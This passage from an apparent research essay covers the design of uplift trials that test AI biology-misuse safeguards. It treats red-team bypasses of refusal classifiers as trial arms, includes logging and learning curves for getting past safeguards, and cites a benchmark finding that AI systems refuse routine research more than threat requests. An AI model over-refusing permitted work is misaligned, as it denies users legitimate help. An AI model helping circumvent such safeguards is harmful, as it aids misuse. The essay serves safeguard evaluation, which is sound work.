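A bypass that scores zero on the first criterion gets an overall rating of 0. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum rating. Anthropic can raise that rating, for example if the bypass has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

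The rating can change while the bypass stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so this would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour rates 0. An uplift trial's result depends on its control arm in the same way. The availability score can also rise overnight if someone publishes a method that only a few specialists knew.

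Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond, so a bypass with a low rating may stay open longer. This could be a problem if developers used the same scale for biology. The scale gives its highest capability score to expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, whereas the main worry in biology is a bypass that helps novices.

### What a trial has to record

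The model's name isn't enough to identify what participants used. When Fable 5 came out, it passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August 2026 and reduced these handovers by about 85%, though virology questions still went to the weaker model. Trials of Fable 5 in July and September could therefore give quite different results, because many of the answers in the July trial would have come from the weaker model. Organisers should record the version of each safeguard, the date of every change, and which model answered each request.

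Organisers should also check that the safeguards are running. The contractors' traffic bypassed the classifiers because it was marked as internal, and a developer could easily mark a trial's accounts the same way. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through the cloud services that offer its models, to confirm that each blocks the same content. Organisers could send test prompts from the trial's own accounts at the start and end of the trial.

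In a long trial, participants' attempts may change the safeguard. If the developer trains the classifier on those attempts, people in the eighth week face a different classifier from people in the first. The organisers need to know whether this happened and when each update took effect.

The record needs a separate entry for monitoring and bans, because a developer may suspend bans for the trial or stop relying on monitoring afterwards. By February 2026 Anthropic had given lower priority to offline monitoring, which it had found hard to act on, but in July it again listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's protections. The entry should show whether bans were in force, how many participants lost an account or would have lost one, what triggered each ban, and how long banned participants took to return.

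The useful facts about each bypass are where it came from, when participants first used it, and when the developer fixed it. In the invented trial, participants scored 50 with a reliable bypass and 22 if they gave up at the first refusal. If the developer fixed that bypass nine days later, the score of 50 applies to attackers who could get all their answers within those nine days. Without the date of the fix, someone reading the result a year later can't tell which score is closer to the current risk.

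## How to design a safeguarded arm for attackers who adapt

Organisers who add a safeguarded arm need to decide what they want to estimate before they decide what to give participants. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. One complained that people don't distinguish between how well users can do a task with AI today and how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, when they are much better at using it. "Uplift with safeguards" is also ambiguous, because it could mean uplift for someone who gives up after a refusal, someone who copies a bypass from a forum, or someone who practises for three months.

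### Refusals as intercurrent events

Clinical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug partway through a trial. They could count those patients' health at the end anyway, use only the measurements from before the patients stopped, or estimate how the patients would have done if they had continued. These choices can give very different results, so the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, expects researchers to choose in advance.

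ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) defines an estimand as a precise description of the effect a trial is meant to measure. An estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome for each person, and how to summarise outcomes across people. It must also cover intercurrent events, such as stopping the drug, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. Intercurrent events are different from missing data, because researchers can still measure the health of a patient who stops the drug but stays in the trial.

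A refusal fits this definition because it happens after participants get the model, is more common in some arms than others, and changes what one can infer about the model from the final score. ICH describes five strategies for handling such events.

Suppose, as before, that the control arm averages 20 points, the safeguarded arm 30 and the helpful-only arm 60. In the safeguarded arm, 60% of participants meet a refusal. They have 10 points at that moment and finish with 22. The other 40% finish with 42.

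| Strategy | Question it answers about refusals | Uplift in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How well do people do in the end, whatever they do after a refusal? | 10 |
| Hypothetical | How well would they do if the model never refused? | 40 |
| Composite | How well do they do if a refusal counts as a score of zero? | −3.2 |
| While on treatment | How far do they get before the first refusal? | 2.8 |
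| Principal stratum | How much does the model help people who would never meet a refusal? | 12 to 22 |

The composite strategy makes sense for death, which ends participation, but an attacker can keep working after a refusal. The while-on-treatment figure compares unfinished work with finished work. The principal stratum figure is a range because nobody knows which control participants would have avoided refusals with the model. The range is based on the assumption that those participants would score between 20 and 30 without the model.

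For misuse, the treatment policy strategy is usually the best starting point because it counts whatever people achieve after adapting. But it represents attackers only if participants can respond to refusals as attackers can. The hypothetical strategy is also useful if organisers say exactly which scenario they mean, as ICH requires. "If the model had not refused" could mean that the safeguards failed completely, that somebody published a bypass, or that the attacker had a skilled friend. Organisers can create each scenario in a separate arm and measure the result, which doctors often can't do with patients.

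ICH warns that the treatment policy strategy can make two groups look alike after people stop their assigned treatment. This matters for equivalence tests. If volunteers in the safeguarded arm give up on the model and search the web instead, they become more like the control arm, and the trial may support a claim of safety only because they were easily discouraged. ICH suggests reporting, alongside the main result, how many people stopped their treatment. An uplift trial could likewise report how many participants met a refusal, how many got past one, and how many switched models.

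### What each kind of arm measures

The table compares seven designs. Each estimates uplift over the control arm, for the people or situation described.

| Arm | Whose uplift it estimates | Likely bias | Cost | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguarded access | People who handle refusals alone in the time allowed | Too low for attackers who learn or get help, too high for those who are easily scared off | Low | A lone novice with little time |
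| One supplied bypass | People who have that bypass | Too high or too low, depending on how it compares with what attackers can get | Low once a red team has found it | Someone who copies a published method |
| Several bypasses of graded quality | People with a bypass of each quality | Small if the grades cover what attackers can get | High, because each grade needs its own participants | Copiers and buyers with varying luck |
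| A specialist who helps after refusals | People with expert help | Too high for lone novices | High, because of wages and clustering | A small group with one skilled member |
| Free choice among several models | People who can switch | Too high if credited entirely to the tested model | Moderate | Someone who shops around |
| Repeated rounds with time to learn | People with a given amount of practice | Too low if they are still improving at the end | High, because it takes weeks | A patient attacker |
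| Helpful-only | People facing no safeguards | Too high while safeguards work, but sometimes too low | Low | Anyone, after a complete failure |

Graded bypasses let organisers estimate the effect of a newly found bypass without running another trial. Suppose participants average 38 points with a bypass that preserves 50% of the model's helpfulness and 52 points with one that preserves 90%. If a red team later finds a bypass that preserves 70%, the organisers can estimate a score of about 45. The relationship between a bypass's quality and its usefulness to a novice is more likely to stay the same when safeguards change than a novice's behaviour after a refusal is, but it could still change if the new bypass is harder to use.

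A specialist who knows biology could also tutor participants, and the arm would then measure tutoring as well as circumvention. The specialist should therefore have no training in the subject and should only reword requests that the model has refused, without interpreting the answers.

A free-choice arm accounts for the large differences in what models refuse. On one biology task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), three of Anthropic's models each refused more than half the time, but a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.0, never refused. Refusals would rarely delay someone for long if they could switch between these models.

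Participants who can switch models may even outscore the helpful-only arm, which people often treat as an upper bound. Suppose a project has ten equally difficult parts. Without safeguards, the tested model can help with six of them. Another model can help with four, including two that the tested model can't. Participants who use both can therefore get help with eight parts instead of six. If the tested model's safeguards are weak, participants in the free-choice arm could outscore those in the helpful-only arm.

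The solution is to give the helpful-only arm access to the same other models. Even then, that arm may not be an upper bound if a specialist contributes their own ideas, or if removing the safeguards made the model worse in some other way.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether participants add anything or only pass on the model's answers. Organisers could also run this condition with each supplied bypass. If the model scores 55 alone with a bypass and novices using the same bypass average 38, the novices are having trouble using it. If the model also scores 38, the bypass is probably damaging the answers. Anthropic's three-arm trial couldn't separate these explanations.

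### Learning curves in surgical trials

Surgical researchers have long had to allow for practice, because surgeons make more mistakes when they start using a new operation. A trial that compares a new operation with an established one may therefore be comparing beginners with experts. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* (Corrigan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning curve by its starting level, the rate of improvement, and the level at which performance settles.

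Some trials admit only surgeons who have finished learning the operation. Their results are easy to interpret but apply only to experts. Other trials admit anyone who would normally perform the operation, so the result depends on the surgeons' mix of experience. Corrigan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a new operation could appear worse than the old one, as good, or better, depending only on how many of the surgeons are beginners. They recommend designing trials to estimate the effect at each level of experience.

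*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from the ROLARR trial, which randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to robot-assisted or standard keyhole surgery and recorded whether the surgeon had to switch to open surgery. The odds ratio for switching was 0.61 in favour of the robot (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), so the trial could not show that the robot helped.

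The researchers required at least ten previous robotic operations, hoping to exclude surgeons who were still learning, but some of those included were still learning. When the researchers took experience into account, the estimated odds ratio was about 0.97 for a surgeon with 30 previous robotic operations, 0.56 with 50 and 0.27 with 100. The pattern is suggestive, but only 47 operations switched to open surgery, and surgeons with more experience may have differed in other ways.

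Organisers of uplift trials could record how many hours each participant has spent dealing with the safeguard, and estimate the average score as a function of those hours. One simple curve is

$$S(h) = S_{\max} - (S_{\max} - S_0)\,e^{-h/k},$$

where $S_0$ is the starting score, $S_{\max}$ is the level at which scores settle, and $k$ sets how many hours learning takes. If scores start at 22, settle at 50 and $k$ is 20 hours, participants average 31 after eight hours and 46 after 40. If 80% of attackers practise for eight hours and the rest for 40, their average is 34. If the proportions are reversed, it is 43. Organisers who publish the whole curve let readers apply it to whichever attackers they are worried about.

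Unlike surgical skill, the ability to get past safeguards may come all at once. Suppose each participant finds a bypass at a constant rate and jumps from 22 points to 50 when they do. The group's average would follow exactly the curve above, although nobody improved gradually. After eight hours, the average would be 31, but a third of participants would score 50 and the rest 22. A patch can also push people back to the start, which rarely happens to surgeons. Organisers therefore need each person's scores over time as well as the average.

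### When participants share methods

Standard sample size formulas assume that participants' results are independent. *Clustering in surgical trials* explains that this assumption fails for patients with the same surgeon, because their outcomes tend to be similar. It also fails for participants who share a bypass or consult the same specialist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, warns that participants who know each other may share information, which could also give the control arm indirect help from AI.

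If people work in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two people in the same group, the number of participants must be larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For groups of four with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6.

This correction allows for the extra uncertainty, but sharing also changes the average result. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a bypass alone and members of a group of four share what they find, each has a 34% chance of getting one ($1 - 0.9^4$). The measured uplift is for groups of four and may not hold for lone attackers or forums with thousands of members. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at the level at which people influence one another, which here means assigning whole groups to arms and keeping the groups apart.

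### Patches and rare successes

A patch in the middle of a trial changes the treatment. If participants score 50 before it and 22 after it, and half the results come from each period, the average of 36 describes neither version. Paskov and colleagues list changes to models and safety filters among the main threats to uplift trials, and discuss using a fixed version as one solution. Alternatively, organisers can define the treatment to include patches, as doctors do when they test a planned sequence of drugs. The patches then have to follow a schedule, or a rule such as "ten days after discovery".

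A rare bypass barely changes the average score. Suppose 5% of participants find one and score 60, while the others score 22. The average is 23.9, which makes the safeguard look effective for everyone, although one person in 20 got almost all of the model's help. In a group of 20, there is a 36% chance that nobody finds the bypass. The trial needs 59 people working independently for a 95% chance that at least one of them finds it.

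Reflection's trial of its model Beam shows how a few people can determine an average. Participants averaged 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but only one of the ten Beam users and two of the ten Kimi users scored above zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial had no arm without AI and because a misuse trial should be looking for unusually successful participants. Organisers should report the share of people who pass a threshold set in advance, as well as the mean and the median.

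### How many participants

Suppose the organisers want to detect a difference of 10 points between two arms when scores have a standard deviation of 15. With the 5% significance level and 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.645)^2 \times 15^2}{10^2} \approx 58.5,$$

or 59 people if they work independently. In groups of four with a correlation of 0.2, this becomes 94, which means 24 groups, or 96 people. If the arms are truly equal, the same numbers give a 95% chance of passing an equivalence test with limits of 10 points either way.

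*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early false positives could set a bad precedent. The table shows how many people per arm each standard requires.

| Correlation within groups of four | 5% significance level | 0.5% significance level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 224 |

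Vaccaro and colleagues' standard seems better for deciding whether to release a model, because it is less likely to miss a dangerous one. They also advise against strict corrections for multiple comparisons, because these can hide real risks, and suggest publishing results with and without correction.

Their example of a smallest effect worth detecting, a fivefold increase in performance, doesn't fit every scale. If the control group averages 20 out of 100, a fivefold increase would require a perfect score, and the helpful-only arm's 60 points would fall well short. Organisers should set the smallest important difference based on what people at each score can do.

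### An illustrative protocol

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. An uplift trial is part of the evidence, but organisers can't choose its arms until the developer has specified the attackers. In this protocol, the assumed attackers are novices who work in small groups, have a few hours a week, and can use several AI models.

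**Task.** Participants plan a harmless laboratory project and solve problems that arise. The developer retrains a copy of its safeguards to treat this project as forbidden, much as Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless mathematics. A red team then checks that the copy takes about as long to bypass as the deployed safeguards. Without retraining, refusals of the harmless project could be erratic. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that nearly every AI system it tested refused routine research more often than requests designed to represent threats, apparently because the safeguards reacted to surface wording.

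Each of the six arms has 24 groups of four people, for 576 participants in total. Everyone has web search with AI summaries blocked. All arms except the control also have two other AI models, behind filters that make them refuse about as often as they would refuse dangerous requests.

| Arm | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|
| Control | None, and no other AI models |
| Other models | None |
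| Safeguarded | With safeguards |
| Partial bypass | With safeguards, plus a bypass that works on half of a set of test requests |
| Strong bypass | With safeguards, plus a bypass that works on nine in ten and barely affects the answers |
| Helpful-only | Without safeguards |

Before assigning groups at random, the organisers sort them by their members' experience with AI and biology, so that each arm gets a similar mix. All groups get the same tasks on the same dates. In the Boston trial, participants could choose what to attempt, and some tasks opened only after others were complete, so Hong and colleagues could not cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from differences in who attempted it and when.

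**Duration.** Participants attend one four-hour session a week for six weeks, while the safeguards stay fixed. The main outcome is the group's score in the sixth week. The developer then patches every bypass it can find in the logs, and the three arms with safeguards continue for two more weeks on a matched task. Half of the groups do the two tasks in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the patch.

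**Incentives.** Participants earn $30 an hour, and the six best groups in each arm win $400 per person. Prizes depend only on the quality of the work, so people have no reason to use a bypass that doesn't help. Competing within an arm gives everyone the same chance of winning and discourages groups from sharing methods with rivals.

**Logging.** For each refusal, the platform records the time, whether the model or a separate filter refused, what the participant did next, and whether they eventually got an answer. It also records every change of model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that provider filters, not the models, caused most refusals in most of the setups it tested, so the log needs to separate the two. Each week, participants estimate how long they would need to get past the safeguards.

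**Rules for adaptation.** The organisers register these rules before the trial starts:

- Groups may use any bypass they find or see published, but the organisers don't pass it on to other groups.
- If a supplied bypass stops working, the organisers replace it within a day with another of the same measured quality.
- If a developer releases an important new model, the organisers note the date but don't add it.
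- If a model produces hazardous material, the organisers pause the session and review it.

Registering the plan publicly would reveal the bypasses. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry, where independent reviewers could check the plan before data collection and auditors could read it later.

The main analysis compares participants by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did after a refusal. The organisers also estimate scores by hours of practice and report the share of participants who reach 70 points, the level that experts judged workable before the trial. They treat differences between kinds of participant as exploratory, because *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing them takes about four times as many people.

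This protocol mainly tests what the AI Security Institute calls system safeguards, which stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Identity checks and account bans need separate tests, in line with the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

### Combining the arms

No single arm represents all attackers, but organisers can average the arms using the probability that an attacker is in each situation. If $p_i$ is the probability of situation $i$ and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the average score in the matching arm, the combined uplift is

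$$U = \sum_i p_i \bar{Y}_i - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose the trial gives these invented results.

| Arm | Mean score | Share reaching 70 points |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 0% |
| Other models | 28 | 1% |
| Safeguarded | 32 | 1% |
| Partial bypass | 38 | 2% |
| Strong bypass | 52 | 12% |
| Helpful-only | 62 | 30% |

Experts then estimate that 70% of attackers will get no bypass from outside their group, 20% will get a partial one, 8% will get a strong one, and 2% will face safeguards that have failed completely. The combined mean is

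$$0.70 \times 32 + 0.20 \times 38 + 0.08 \times 52 + 0.02 \times 62 = 35.4.$$

This is 15.4 points above web search and 7.4 points above what attackers could do with the other models alone. The next table repeats the calculation with different probabilities of no bypass, partial bypass, strong bypass and complete failure, listed in that order.

| Scenario | Probabilities | Uplift over web search | Uplift over other models | Share reaching 70 points |
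|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bypasses | 90%, 8%, 2%, 0% | 12.9 | 4.9 | 1.3% |
| Middle estimate | 70%, 20%, 8%, 2% | 15.4 | 7.4 | 2.7% |
| Many bypasses | 40%, 25%, 25%, 10% | 21.5 | 13.5 | 6.9% |
| Everyone gets a strong bypass | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 32 | 24 | 12% |

The probabilities affect the share of attackers who reach 70 points far more than they affect the mean. Between the scenarios with few and many bypasses, uplift over web search rises by about two thirds, but the share reaching 70 points becomes more than five times as high. In the middle estimate, the 10% of attackers who have a strong bypass or face no safeguards make up nearly 60% of those who reach 70 points.

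With 96 people per arm and a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the 95% confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from about 10.7 to 20.1 points above web search. This interval covers only chance variation in the scores, so organisers should also publish the table of scenarios. The shares of people who reach 70 points are much less certain. A share of 1% is one person out of 96, and the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 6%.

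The probabilities should cover only bypasses that come from outside the group, because the safeguarded arm's average already includes those that participants find themselves. Evidence on how often public bypasses appear, how long they last and what sellers charge can inform the estimates, but they will still depend mostly on expert judgement. The calculation also assumes that attackers who get a strong bypass are no more capable than the rest. If skilled people are more likely to get one, the true uplift is higher than the calculated figure.

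### Cost and sample size

This protocol would cost about $484,000 in wages and $58,000 in prizes, plus the cost of staff, graders, the red team and computing. Organisers could save money by starting with only the control and helpful-only arms, which would cost about $157,000 in wages and prizes. If an equivalence test shows that even the helpful-only model gives no important uplift, they don't need the other arms. If the model does give uplift, the second stage, which tests the other arms, needs a new control arm because search engines and participants' familiarity with AI may have changed.

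Repeating the whole trial for every model would be impractical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction looks dangerous. This could work for helpful-only uplift but would be risky for safeguarded uplift, because a formula fitted under old safeguards may fail when attackers adapt to new ones (the Lucas critique). For safeguards, it would be better to update the estimated probabilities of getting a bypass whenever new red-team results come in.

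Most organisers could not recruit 576 people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies with eight and ten. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power. A small trial is good for this, because organisers could find in ten people's logs a response to refusals that nobody had thought of. But ten people are too few to support a claim that safeguards have removed the uplift.

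### Safety and ethics

Using a harmless topic avoids giving participants hazardous information, but the methods for getting past safeguards may also work on dangerous topics. Organisers can supply a bypass through a tool that applies it without showing how it works, as Anthropic did, but they can't hide methods that participants invent themselves. They could screen applicants, require confidentiality, restrict access to the logs, and delay publication until the developer has had time to fix any new bypass.

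Bounty programmes already pay people to defeat safeguards, but bounty hunters usually arrive with the skill, whereas an uplift trial might teach it to hundreds of novices. If the organisers can't vet participants properly, this is a reason to drop the ordinary safeguarded arm and keep the arms with supplied bypasses. They would then lose the only direct evidence of what novices do by themselves. No choice of arms can reproduce an attacker's fear of being caught, because participants know that nobody will report them to the police.

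### Leaving safeguards to red teams

Some would go further and run uplift trials only on helpful-only models, leaving safeguards entirely to red teams. There are good reasons to do this. Helpful-only results don't go out of date when the developer patches a classifier, the effects are larger and so easier to detect, and professionals are much better than novices at finding weaknesses in safeguards. A developer that can afford only one trial should probably do this and combine the result with red-team times, as Clymer and colleagues do.

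But that calculation assumes that safeguards only slow people down, which red teams can't check. They can show that a bypass exists and measure how good the model's answers are with it, but only a trial can show whether a novice given the same bypass notices a bad answer, asks useful follow-up questions, or switches to another model. If the helpful-only arm shows substantial uplift, the most valuable addition is therefore an arm that gives novices a strong bypass. This tests whether they can use what the red team found without requiring them to find it themselves.
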